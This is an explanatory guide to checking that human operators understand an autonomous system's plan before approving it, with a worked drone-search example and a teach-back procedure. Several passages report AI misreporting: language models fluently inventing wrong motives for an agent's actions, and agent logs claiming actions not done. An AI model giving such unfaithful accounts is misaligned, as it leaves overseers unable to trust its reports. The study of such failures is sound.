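# Checking that human operators understand an autonomous system's plan

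## Why approving a plan does not show that it is understood

A comprehension check requires an operator to show, not just say, that they understand what an autonomous system is about to do. The operator is whoever approves the system's plans, supervises it or works alongside it. The system may be a drone, a ground robot or a software agent, which is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal and changes them as new information arrives. Researchers call it human-machine teaming when people and autonomous systems depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal.

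Older machines seldom needed this kind of check. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with a drone that replaces a human wingman. The autopilot performs one rigid function, which the pilot can easily verify. With the drone, the pilot gives up control and needs to know whether it will help in a crisis and whether its software classifies the same things as threats as the pilot does. They describe automation as carrying out a narrow task within limits set by a designer, while an autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations it was not programmed for. They acknowledge that the distinction depends on the observer, since both kinds of machine are deterministic. It matters to the operator whether the conditions that determine the machine's next action are evident. Often they are not, and the last convenient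 time to find out what they are is when the operator is asked to approve the plan.

### What a plan contains and what approval is for

An autonomous system's plan consists of its goal, its steps, the conditions under which it will change course, and the limits it will keep to. For a drone that inspects a power line, the plan includes a route and an altitude, what to do if the battery runs low or the radio link is lost, and areas the drone may not enter. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a US Department of Defense research programme's robot, which carries a squad's supplies to a rally point in simulated missions. Its planning software weighs the mission against the robot's remaining resources and chooses whether to move forward, go round an obstacle or seek cover. For a software agent that moves a company's customer records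 to a new database, the plan includes the order of copying, what to do if the record counts disagree afterwards, and whether the agent may delete the old copy.

Approval keeps a human responsible and lets the operator add what the software lacks. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes people and software sharing decisions while the human holds ultimate authority. In the report's example, a planning agent assigns a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the need for surveillance grows more urgent. The operator can raise the weight that the agent gives to timeliness and look at the revised plan, or can propose sending a drone instead. To do either, the operator must know that the first plan gave timeliness too little weight. An operator who has seen only the route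 cannot make that correction, even if they know the bridge well.

Approval is also supposed to catch mistakes. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, use the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting an AI's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting the wrong ones. As long as the plans are good, an operator who understands them and one who approves out of habit leave identical records. The records differ only when a plan is bad, and by then the operator acting out of habit has already approved it. Refusals are hardly better evidence of understanding, since an operator may reject a sound plan out of general distrust, which human-factors researchers call disuse.

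Even careful operators can rely too much on a system. Researchers working with RoboLeader, a planning agent that acts as an intermediary between one operator and a team of robots, found that people grew complacent when the agent had a high level of autonomy. High reliability, inexperience and a heavy workload also encourage complacency. So although a good track record is a reason to trust a system, it also makes each new approval weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the plan.

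### Mental models, situation awareness and transparency

An operator should have a mental model of the system, which is an understanding of how it works and how their own behaviour affects it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, take this definition from the design researcher Donald Norman and add that people adjust the model with every interaction. In a team, some of this knowledge has to overlap, and Barnes and colleagues call the overlap a shared mental model. They limit it to what each partner must know about the other's role, so the operator need not be able to run the route-finding algorithm.

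Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator of the inspection drone perceives that the battery is at 40 per cent and that the wind has picked up. She comprehends that the flight home, into the wind, will take more power than the flight out. She then projects that the drone will turn back before it reaches the last two pylons. Each phase builds on the one before it, and a person can stop at any of them.

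Transparency is how far a system's interface lets the operator see what lies behind its actions. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues based their situation awareness-based agent transparency model on Endsley's three phases, using them to list the information an agent should provide. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. On the mule's display, level 1 shows its location, resources and current goal. Level 2 adds the factor that weighs most in its choice, such as saving time, and level 3 adds the projected arrival time and resource use. Unlike Endsley's phases, the levels are independent, so a display can show a forecast without giving any reasons for it.

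In most experiments with simulated military tasks, operators made better decisions when displays covered more of the levels, though Barnes and colleagues caution that each trial captured only a single moment. But the model specifies what a display should show, so a designer can meet it in full without learning whether a particular operator has taken in any of the information.

### Information shown, understanding felt and understanding demonstrated

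Suppose the drone's plan contains the line "on loss of radio link, return home". The operator has read it and feels sure of what it means. Asked where the drone will be one minute after the link fails, the operator says it will be retracing its route along the power line. In fact, this drone will climb to a preset height and fly straight back, across a motorway. Neither reading the line nor feeling sure of it alerted the operator to the mistake.

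What the screen showed, whether the operator feels they understand the plan, and whether they actually understand it each require different evidence. An auditor can establish the first by inspecting the interface, and a questionnaire can record the second. Understanding is an ability, so testing it requires the operator to explain the plan, predict what the system will do, or notice that something is wrong. Chromik and colleagues use a similarly demanding definition, under which a person understands an algorithm if they can see what causes its actions and can predict how a change in the situation would alter them. They also observe that researchers often judge explanations by users' own ratings, collected once, with little incentive for the users to reflect.

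The philosophical paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that understanding and the sense of understanding are often disconnected. People can feel that they understand something when they don't, or understand it without feeling that they do. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on eight loan requests, some without help and others with an AI's advice and one of several styles of explanation. One style, the counterfactual, described what would have to differ in an application for the AI's prediction to change. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than other styles, yet counterfactuals improved the accuracy of their decisions overall. Making a correct loan decision doesn't require understanding the AI, however, and counterfactuals increased reliance on the AI mainly when it was right, so some of the gain may have come from agreeing more often with good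 advice. Even so, a designer who chose explanation styles by how understandable participants found them would have rejected one that improved decisions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The more dangerous error is to feel that one understands something when one does not. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this error the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can.

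Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge of a crossbow. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to lead causally to the next. They then answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Ratings fell after the writing. A later calculation from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies put the effect at d = 0.49, a drop of about half a standard deviation in the average rating.

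The size of the drop depended on the kind of knowledge. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that ratings fell little or not at all for facts, the plots of stories, and procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would have lowered those ratings too. A plan is partly a procedure and partly a mechanism, so an operator may judge quite accurately whether they know the list of steps and still be badly wrong about whether they know what would make the system abandon one of them. This is an inference, since no one in these experiments rated a plan, but it suggests that self-reports are least reliable at levels 2 and 3 of the transparency model.

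Several proposed causes of the illusion of understanding apply closely to operators. Chromik and colleagues note that people mistake knowing the names of a system's main parts for knowing how those parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing how to operate a device, as an experienced drone pilot does, and knowing how it produces its behaviour. People also become more confident in their own understanding when they know that others understand something. Wilson cites experiments in which participants claimed more understanding of invented phenomena after hearing that scientists understood them. Operators may likewise feel better informed because they know that engineers designed and tested the system. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that easy access to answers from search engines and AI is likely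 to increase such illusions.

The ratings may fall for reasons other than people discovering gaps in their understanding. One possible reason is regression to the mean, in which first ratings that were high only by chance drift back towards the average at the second rating. Wilson notes that nobody had tested this directly, because no experiment had repeated the procedure with the same people. But ratings barely fall for facts and procedures, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Wilson also reviews a 2023 experiment in which people who merely copied out an explanation lowered their ratings too, though by less than those who wrote their own, so some of the drop does not depend on trying and failing to explain.

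Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform where a machine-learning model predicted each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with shading to mark how far each fact about a borrower, such as the number of dependants, had pushed the prediction up or down. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part online. They explored the table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, answered eight prediction questions, and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

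| Moment of the self-rating | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's confidence, but their answers gave little support for it. Of the eight questions, the online group got 2.66 right on average and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would have produced 1.86. Both groups had learned something, but far less than a rating above the middle of the scale implies.

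Writing an explanation lowered the ratings markedly in the moderated group, whose members spent nearly 11 minutes on it. The online group spent under seven minutes, and its ratings barely changed. Answering the prediction questions did not lower confidence in either group, even though people got most of the answers wrong. Their confidence fell when they saw the correct answers beside their own. An operator who fails a check will therefore often not notice, so someone or something else has to mark the answers.

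The gap may not be the same size for plans. These participants had to work out the general behaviour of a complex model from individual cases, which is harder than following one plan for one mission, and most reported no practical knowledge of AI. A trained operator with a short plan should do better, but only testing that operator on that plan can establish how much better.

### Measuring understanding and improving it

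A comprehension check can both measure and improve an operator's understanding, often at the same time. Chromik and colleagues asked for written explanations partly because earlier research had found that explaining something to oneself reveals a good deal about one's mental model and may also refine it.

Answering questions about a plan can teach the operator about it, which helps in training but makes understanding harder to measure. An operator who realises halfway through an answer that the drone must cross the motorway knows more at the end of the check than at the start, and the score does not match either state exactly. Feedback adds to the difficulty, because repeating a question after a correction may test only whether the operator remembers the correction. A check meant for measurement should use fresh questions and withhold hints, while one meant for teaching should give the right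 answer promptly and let the operator try again. The choice depends on who needs the result. Whoever decides whether the plan may run needs to know what the operator understands at the end, but a designer testing the display needs the operator's first answers, before any correction.

There are three main ways to check whether an operator understands a plan. In a teach-back, the operator explains the plan in their own words, and a person or program corrects any gaps and checks again. With prediction and what-if questions, the operator says what the system will do in a stated situation, or how the plan or its outcome would change if one condition or step were different. With inserted errors, someone puts a fault into the plan to see whether the operator finds it.

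## Deciding what the operator must understand

Any check requires someone to compare the operator's answers with a list of facts, called the answer key. The key's author should write it before writing any questions, because otherwise the questions can easily cover whatever is simplest to ask about.

In an invented plan, a drone helps search for a missing walker by photographing three sectors of moorland, A, B and C. It covers A first, then C, and leaves B until last because the fog over B may clear by then. When the battery falls to 30 per cent, the drone turns home. If the radio link fails, it carries on with its task for 60 seconds, then flies home along a fixed route if the link is still down. It stays below 120 metres throughout. The drone cannot detect fog, so before it leaves C, the operator must check B and order the drone home if the fog has not cleared.

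### What the key contains

A key may need up to six kinds of entry: the goal, the order of the steps and the reason for it, the events that make the system change course, what the system does when communication fails, its limits, and what the operator must do. The reason for the order matters as much as the order itself, because an operator who knows only that the drone flies to A, then C, then B will see no need to change the plan if the fog drifts from B to C.

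The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sets out what an automated system should communicate to the people working with it. The guide, written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, is based on a survey of the research literature. Its requirements include the system's goals and intentions, the actions it can and cannot accomplish, changes of plan, and how the operator can override it. They also include the assumptions behind the system's calculations and any information it did not consider when generating its solution, both of which someone writing a key could easily overlook. In the search plan, for example, the drone has no information about whether the fog has lifted by the time it reaches B.

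McDermott and colleagues expect designers to adapt these requirements to each system by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in every role. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), designers have to find out who needs explanations and what the system will be doing, because there is no easily reusable definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable. The paper also covers explanations of what would prevent the system from doing something in the future. A key should therefore include actions that an operator might reasonably expect but the system will not take.

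*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) offers a useful pattern for wording an entry. It requires a drone's explanation to include the key information the drone had, the decision it made and the reason for it. The battery entry would then record the 30 per cent reading, the turn for home, and the need to keep enough charge for the return flight.

Communication failure needs its own entry because the operator cannot correct the system while the link is down. The system may also respond in stages. *Plane Failsafe Function*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes a short failsafe, during which the aircraft can circle to try to recover the signal, followed by a long failsafe that determines what the aircraft does if the loss persists. The delay before the short failsafe is programmable, so an operator cannot safely assume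 that two aircraft with the same software will behave alike.

An accident in 2006 shows why the entry should also include the conditions the behaviour depends on. A Predator B drone operated by US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, in the aviation safety library SKYbrary, the pilot had just switched control consoles and noticed that the drone was not maintaining altitude, but did not know why. The pilot cut the link to start the lost-link procedure, in which the drone was meant to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a predetermined course. But the engine had no power, so the drone kept descending.

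The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not used the checklist when switching consoles, which led to the fuel valve being shut off, and that the required flight instructor was absent from the control station. It did not attribute the crash to a misunderstanding of the lost-link procedure. Still, the pilot would have passed a check that asked only what the drone does when the link fails. A better entry would add that the climb requires engine power.

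### Which items are critical

An item is critical if getting it wrong would change the operator's decision to approve the plan or to intervene. To apply this rule, the author of the key takes each entry, writes down the most plausible wrong version of it, and works out what an operator who believed that version would do. The item is critical if that operator would act differently from one who knew the truth. This is the key for the invented search plan:

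| Item | Correct answer | What an operator with a wrong belief might do | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Photograph A, B and C to help find a missing walker | Thinks the search is for a car: approves the same flight | No |
| 2. Order and reason | A, C, B, with B last because of fog | Expects B second: stops the drone when it heads for C | Yes |
| 3. Change of course | Turns home at 30% battery, with or without a radio link, even if the search is unfinished | Expects it to finish first: approves a search too long for the battery | Yes |
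| 4. Lost link | Carries on for 60 seconds, then flies a fixed route home | Expects it to hover: approves without checking the weather along the route | Yes |
| 5. Limit | Stays below 120 metres | Thinks the limit is 100 metres: approves the same flight, as there are no other aircraft nearby | No |
| 6. Operator's task | Check the fog over B before the drone leaves C, and order it home if B has not cleared | Thinks the drone can detect fog: lets it fly into B | Yes |

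The drone is not allowed to fly until the operator gets all four critical items right. The pass mark determines how many of the other items the operator may miss.

Whether an item is critical depends on the circumstances. If a rescue helicopter joined the search, the height limit would become critical. The goal is not critical here because the drone would photograph the same ground whatever the searchers were looking for. For a software agent that chooses its own steps, the goal would usually be critical, because the agent uses it to decide what to do when a step fails.

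*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) applies a similar rule to the much bigger decision of whether an organisation should deploy an advanced AI system. The decision-maker keeps a register of what they do not understand. For each entry, they record how well they understand it, from "not at all" to "fully", and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it does not, they record the gap and leave it. Otherwise, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

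The main example is a fictional robot manufacturer that is considering using an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The decision-makers understand only the role of the AI model's internal architecture and of the measures for overseeing the agent. They don't need to understand the architecture better, because only the model's results matter to them. Their limited understanding of the oversight measures is a serious gap, because the decision depends on how well those measures work. Another entry concerns defective code in products that customers already have. A partial understanding of this is enough while they are deciding whether to keep investing in safety controls, but not when they decide on deployment. An operator's key needs the same review whenever the decision changes, even if the plan stays the same.

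One weakness of the rule is that the author has to guess what operators might wrongly believe. An author who never imagines that someone could think the drone has a fog sensor will not mark item 6 as critical. Interviews with operators help, as do wrong answers from earlier checks. The rule also ignores how likely a mistake is, which is reasonable for a short key because a question about an obvious critical item takes little time and a wrong belief about it could have serious consequences.

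### Where the facts should come from

The author should take the facts from the waypoints, thresholds and commands that the planner outputs for the system to execute, or from a simulation of the plan. The facts should not come from the system's own explanation, even if a language model has already written one in plain English, because any mistake in the explanation would become a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the explanation of the search plan wrongly stated that the drone hovers when the link fails. An operator who repeated that error would pass, and one who had learned the correct behavior from the flight settings would fail.

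Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested explanations of this kind. Their agent adjusted electricity generation using data on German demand, and a language model explained each action in one sentence. They selected cases in which the agent moved generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner ranked an action in the opposite direction higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action fluently in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The numbers in the explanations were correct, but the models supplied wrong motives that sounded sensible, such as saving costs or smoothing demand. The reasons in a key are therefore especially at risk of being wrong if its author copies them from an explanation.

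These rates may not apply elsewhere. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which invites a justification. Raval and colleagues did not adequately record how they selected the cases, and the models are well behind those of late 2026. No operators took part, so the experiment does not show how many people would have believed the explanations.

A second test by Raval and colleagues shows that using the planner's output as the answer key also has a limit. They added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten time steps, and none of the 30 explanations the models wrote in that period mentioned a problem. Such a key would have contained the same false readings. It would still have been right for a comprehension check, because the agent was going to act on those readings, but someone has to check separately whether the system's information is true.

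Software can help write the key if it ties every entry to a record. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of turning an agent's log into a structured report, using the same language model for both. In one, the model wrote the whole report at once. In the other, it proposed entries step by step, and conventional software discarded any that did not point to a suitable event in the log. Vineis and colleagues scored each report by how much of a human annotator's own reconstruction it matched, counting any discrepancy in an entry as an error. The step-by-step reports averaged 0.816 out of 1, and those written at once averaged 0.061.

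The same experiment shows that a reviewer cannot assume an explanation is accurate because it seems complete. When the model wrote a plain-English account directly from the log, human evaluators rated 73 per cent of the accounts positively for covering the essentials, but judged 46 per cent unfaithful to what the agent had done. These logs recorded finished tasks, whereas an operator approves a plan before it runs, so the nearest equivalent to the log would be the planner's output file or the log of a simulated run.

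A log can be wrong as well if it contains the agent's own account of its actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. In one pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, when the cart contained only two. Wherever possible, whoever writes a key should check the cart itself, or the equivalent setting in the drone's configuration.

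Simulation is most useful for events that may never happen on a given flight, and for rules that interact. PX4, another open-source drone autopilot, has a web page called *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* that runs the same failsafe code as the vehicle. Users set the vehicle type, parameters and conditions, and see how the drone would respond. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that when several failsafes are triggered together, the drone takes the more severe action, so it lands if one calls for a return home and another for a landing. An operator who had learned each rule separately could easily predict a return. Item 3 of the search drone's key covers a similar overlap with the words "with or without a radio link", since the battery could reach 30 per cent during the 60 seconds after the link fails.

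The simulator's settings must match those of the real drone. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* warns that some failsafes are off by default in one kind of simulation, to make it easier to use. An author who missed this could conclude that the drone carries on when the real one would turn back. The web simulator also uses the latest version of the code, so its results may not hold for a drone with older software.

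### How much detail to include

An operator who approves only the outline of a plan cannot catch an error in a single command. Suppose an agent moving customer records to a new database plans to run a delete command on a folder that also holds the only backup. The outline of its plan would still look sound. But an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Zhu and Cai (2026) describe both problems in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

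Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed both problems in studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants could see a detailed record of the browser agent's steps, which many found long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed this.

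In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The groups of tasks differed between summaries, so the exact gap means little. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, an interface based on the list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed errors were more confident that the agent was right.

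All three studies concerned finished or ongoing work, and none tested an answer key. But the errors people missed were often single values or unstated assumptions, and people did not find them by knowing the general process. An answer key should therefore contain the values and assumptions the decision depends on.

The author can find these by applying the rule for critical items to individual commands. If one wrong value in a command would change the operator's decision, that value belongs in the key. For the search drone, the key includes the 30 per cent threshold, the 60-second wait and the route home, but not the interval between photographs, as long as the pictures overlap. For the database agent, it includes the exact folder the agent will delete. When a plan has thousands of commands, it is sensible to start with those that nobody can undo.

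The operator does not have to understand everything that matters themselves. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", where the decision-maker understands the role of something and has good grounds to trust the people who understand it in full. The search drone's operator could rely on an engineer's check of the battery calculation, as long as the operator knows that the result is 30 per cent and what happens at that point. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify such trust when it depends on a chain of people, each relying on the next.

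### What the operator must be able to do with the facts

An operator could memorise all six items and still be unable to use them. Barrett and colleagues therefore set the things a decision-maker must understand against five capabilities. In their method there are four such "objects of understanding": the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice to frame the decision that way rather than another. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The same capabilities can be applied to a plan:

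| Capability | What Barrett and colleagues mean by it | Example from the search plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | Work out why the fog makes C a better second sector than B |
| Explain | Give a coherent account in one's own words | Describe the flight to a colleague |
| Predict | Work out what would follow from a change | Say what the drone does if the link fails over C |
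| Challenge | Find weaknesses and errors | Notice that a copy of the plan has a 3% battery threshold |
| Revise | Work out what would have to change to support the decision | Suggest a new order after the fog moves to C |

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these capabilities for the fictional robot manufacturer. In one set, the decision-maker reconstructs how the coding agent could cause harm without looking at the safety documents, then explains the system to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. The decision-maker also predicts the effects of changes that an expert has kept secret until the test, and looks for two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. Finally, they state what evidence would reverse their recommendation.

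Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether they are practical or can distinguish good understanding from poor. A team of four tried the wider method in a 12-week role-playing exercise, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Preparing the statements of understanding forced team members to acknowledge gaps, even though they had worked directly on the underlying material. That is encouraging, but it comes from people who were helping to develop the method. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important capability to demonstrate.

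Testing five capabilities on each of six items would take 30 questions, too many before a short flight. The operator's job can guide which questions to ask. The lost-link item calls for prediction, because the operator will have to work out where the drone is without a signal from it. The order of the sectors calls for revision, because the fog may move and the order may have to change. An explanation of the whole flight can cover all six items at once, so it is an efficient place to begin.

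## Running a teach-back

In a teach-back, the operator explains the plan, and a listener corrects the gaps and asks for the explanation again. This covers the whole answer key at once, and an operator who talks freely may also reveal a wrong belief that the key's author never thought to ask about.

### Where the method comes from

The British cybernetician Gordon Pask developed "teachback" in the 1970s as part of conversation theory, an account of how people come to share knowledge by talking. After studying a topic, a student taught it back to the teacher. The student had to give their own explanation instead of reciting the lesson, and say how they had arrived at it, because someone who can do both can rebuild the idea after forgetting the words. In experiments with Bernard Scott, students learned to classify invented Martian animals, so none of them could use earlier knowledge. By contrast,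 an operator with a new plan already knows a good deal about drones in general and may use that knowledge to fill gaps in what they know about this particular drone.

Health workers use a shorter version. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), a review of 20 studies, describes a loop in which the patient explains what they have just heard, the health worker clears up any misunderstanding, and the patient explains again until they get it right. The review cites a study in which 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could state it correctly. In the lecture *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"*, Coleman (2026) argues that simply asking patients whether they understand is a poor substitute for teach-back.

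Air traffic control relies on readback, the word-for-word repetition of a message. International rules require pilots to repeat the parts of an instruction that affect safety, such as an altitude or permission to cross a runway, and require the controller to listen and correct mistakes. In the early 1990s the researcher Kim Cardosi analysed recordings from US en route control centres and found that fewer than 1 per cent of controllers' messages led to a communication error.

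But a correct readback can hide a serious misunderstanding. At Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM Boeing 747 correctly read back the route to fly after take-off, and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position, but the captain had begun to take off without permission. The aircraft struck another 747 on the runway, and 583 people died. Fog and overlapping radio messages contributed to the accident, but the readback had confirmed only the route, not whether the crew knew they had to wait.

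Armies expect more from a teach-back than repetition. In *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, Crissman recalls leading an 850-soldier task force in Iraq in 2007 and planning to clear a city, then police it jointly with Iraqi forces. The planning included a "commander's intent", a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end. Crissman then had to confirm that everyone understood the plan the same way and find its greatest risks while there was still time to change it.

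The US Army uses two briefings to check understanding. Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order, telling the commander how they understand the intent and their tasks, and how their mission relates to those of other units. They give a backbrief later, once they have worked out how they will carry out the mission.

The search drone's lost-link rule, to carry on for 60 seconds and then fly a fixed route home, shows how these practices differ.

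| Practice | What a satisfactory answer might sound like | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | "Lost link: continue 60 seconds, then fixed route home." | Whether the operator heard the words |
| Medical teach-back | "If we lose contact, it keeps searching for a minute, then comes back by a set path." | Whether they can restate the meaning |
| Pask's teachback | The same, plus "It waits so that a brief dropout doesn't end the search." | Whether they can also reconstruct the reasoning |
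| Confirmation brief | "We're looking for a walker. If the link goes, the drone brings itself back and I tell the ground team." | Whether they know the purpose, their own task and how it fits with other people's |
| Backbrief | "I'll check the weather along the set path before we launch." | Whether they have turned the plan into workable actions |

The basic procedure for checking an operator's understanding comes from the medical loop. If the operator may have to change the plan, it is worth also asking for reasons, as Pask did. If the plan gives the operator a task, it is worth asking what they will do, as in a backbrief.

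### The procedure

The first step is to explain the plan properly. The *Teach-back checklist* (2020) from Healthy North Coast, an Australian health organisation, is for people observing health workers. It covers whether the worker used plain language, avoided speaking too fast, and found out what the person already understood. The worker should also say that they are responsible for explaining clearly, which makes it less embarrassing for the other person to get something wrong.

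*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) likewise describes teach-back as a check on the professional's communication rather than a test of the parent's knowledge or memory. This is only partly true for an operator, because the drone stays on the ground until they get the critical items right. A listener who pretends the operator isn't being tested will lose their trust the first time someone fails. It is more honest to say, "I need to find out what the briefing left unclear, and we can't launch until we've sorted it out."

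Next, the listener takes the plan out of view. Otherwise the operator can read it out with a few words changed, and the listener learns very little from hearing the plan's own phrases. Copying may also indicate poor understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people writing software with AI coding agents, participants who copied the task's criteria into their instructions to the agent understood the code least, and those who added code syntax understood it best, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. Copying may have been a sign of low effort rather than the cause of poor understanding, but either way it is a reason to ask the operator to try again in different words.

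Hiding the plan turns the check partly into a memory test. It would be a mistake to fail an operator for forgetting the height limit if it will be on screen throughout the flight. The listener can leave a plain map of the sectors in view, since it does not reveal what would make the drone change course.

The listener then asks the operator to explain the plan, for example by saying, "Tell me what the drone will do from take-off to landing, including anything that could change along the way. Imagine I'm taking over from you." The last sentence matters because people leave out what they think the other person already knows. An operator talking to the engineer who wrote the plan may skip much of it out of politeness.

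As the operator talks, the listener marks each item in the key as right, wrong, missing or vague. Vague answers are the hardest to catch, because a fluent speaker can make them sound complete. The listener can check for vagueness by asking whether the same sentence would be true of a different plan. "It follows its lost-link procedure" is true of a drone that hovers, one that lands and one that flies home, so the listener gives no credit for it. The listener should let the operator finish before correcting anything, because an early correction can give away the answer to a later item.

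A listener who corrects a wrong belief should name it as well as give the right answer. In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks*, Groß, Richter and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of wording with a small humanoid robot that told people how to prepare medicines for fictional patients on a touchscreen. Fifteen people heard only plain instructions, such as "Crush the pill". For another 15, the robot's software chose the wording based on where they looked and how well they had done so far. The robot could say "Do not break the pill, crush it", or hesitate to give them time to think.

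The second group took longer to react but had an error rate almost 23 per cent lower. The experiment had few participants and mixed negations with hesitations, so it cannot show how much the negations helped on their own. Still, it takes little effort to say "The drone does not hover. It carries on searching for 60 seconds", and the operator learns from the first sentence which belief to give up.

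The operator then explains the corrected part again without looking at the plan. If they do so straight away, they may only repeat what they just heard. The listener can cover another item first and come back, or ask how the corrected fact affects the operator's own job. The operator has to work that out because the correction did not include the answer.

The loop ends when the operator has given every critical item correctly, without help, in their most recent explanation, and has enough of the other items right to reach the pass mark. The number of rounds also needs a limit. In one study in Talevski and colleagues' review, 86 per cent of 42 hospital patients with lung disease used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after a second. Plans may take longer, because using an inhaler involves a fixed set of movements that the patient can practise. But an operator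 who is still wrong after two corrections probably needs a different explanation rather than a third repetition. Someone else could explain the plan, or the planner could simplify it. If neither works, the drone should not fly under that operator's supervision.

Even when a teach-back works perfectly, the operator may be accurately restating a bad plan. An operator who correctly explains that the drone will turn home with 3 per cent of its battery left has shown that they know the plan, but the drone will still crash. So the listener should finish by asking what the operator would change.

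Experienced operators can be good at spotting flaws in an agent's reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, control simulated traffic. The display showed which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. Controllers noticed that Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, though the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". They had identified excessive caution in the agent, but a check that only compared their account with the agent's plan would not have recorded it.

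### A fluent answer that misses the lost-link rule

The search drone's operator has read the plan, and a colleague now has the key. The colleague hides the plan and asks for the whole flight. The operator answers without hesitating:

"It's photographing three sectors to help find the walker. It does A first, then C, and leaves B until last because the fog may have cleared by then. It stays under 120 metres. At 30 per cent battery it heads home, even if it hasn't finished or we've lost the link. If the link drops, it follows its lost-link procedure without input from us. It can't detect fog, so I check B before it leaves C, and if B hasn't cleared I bring it home."

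The operator gets five of the six items right, including three of the four critical ones, and uses the correct term for the sixth, so the teach-back sounds like a pass. But "goes into its lost-link procedure and looks after itself" would be true of almost any drone, so the colleague marks the item as vague and says, "Take me through the lost-link procedure. What does the drone do, in order?"

"It holds its position and waits for the signal," the operator says. "If the battery drops to 30 per cent before the signal's back, it comes home."

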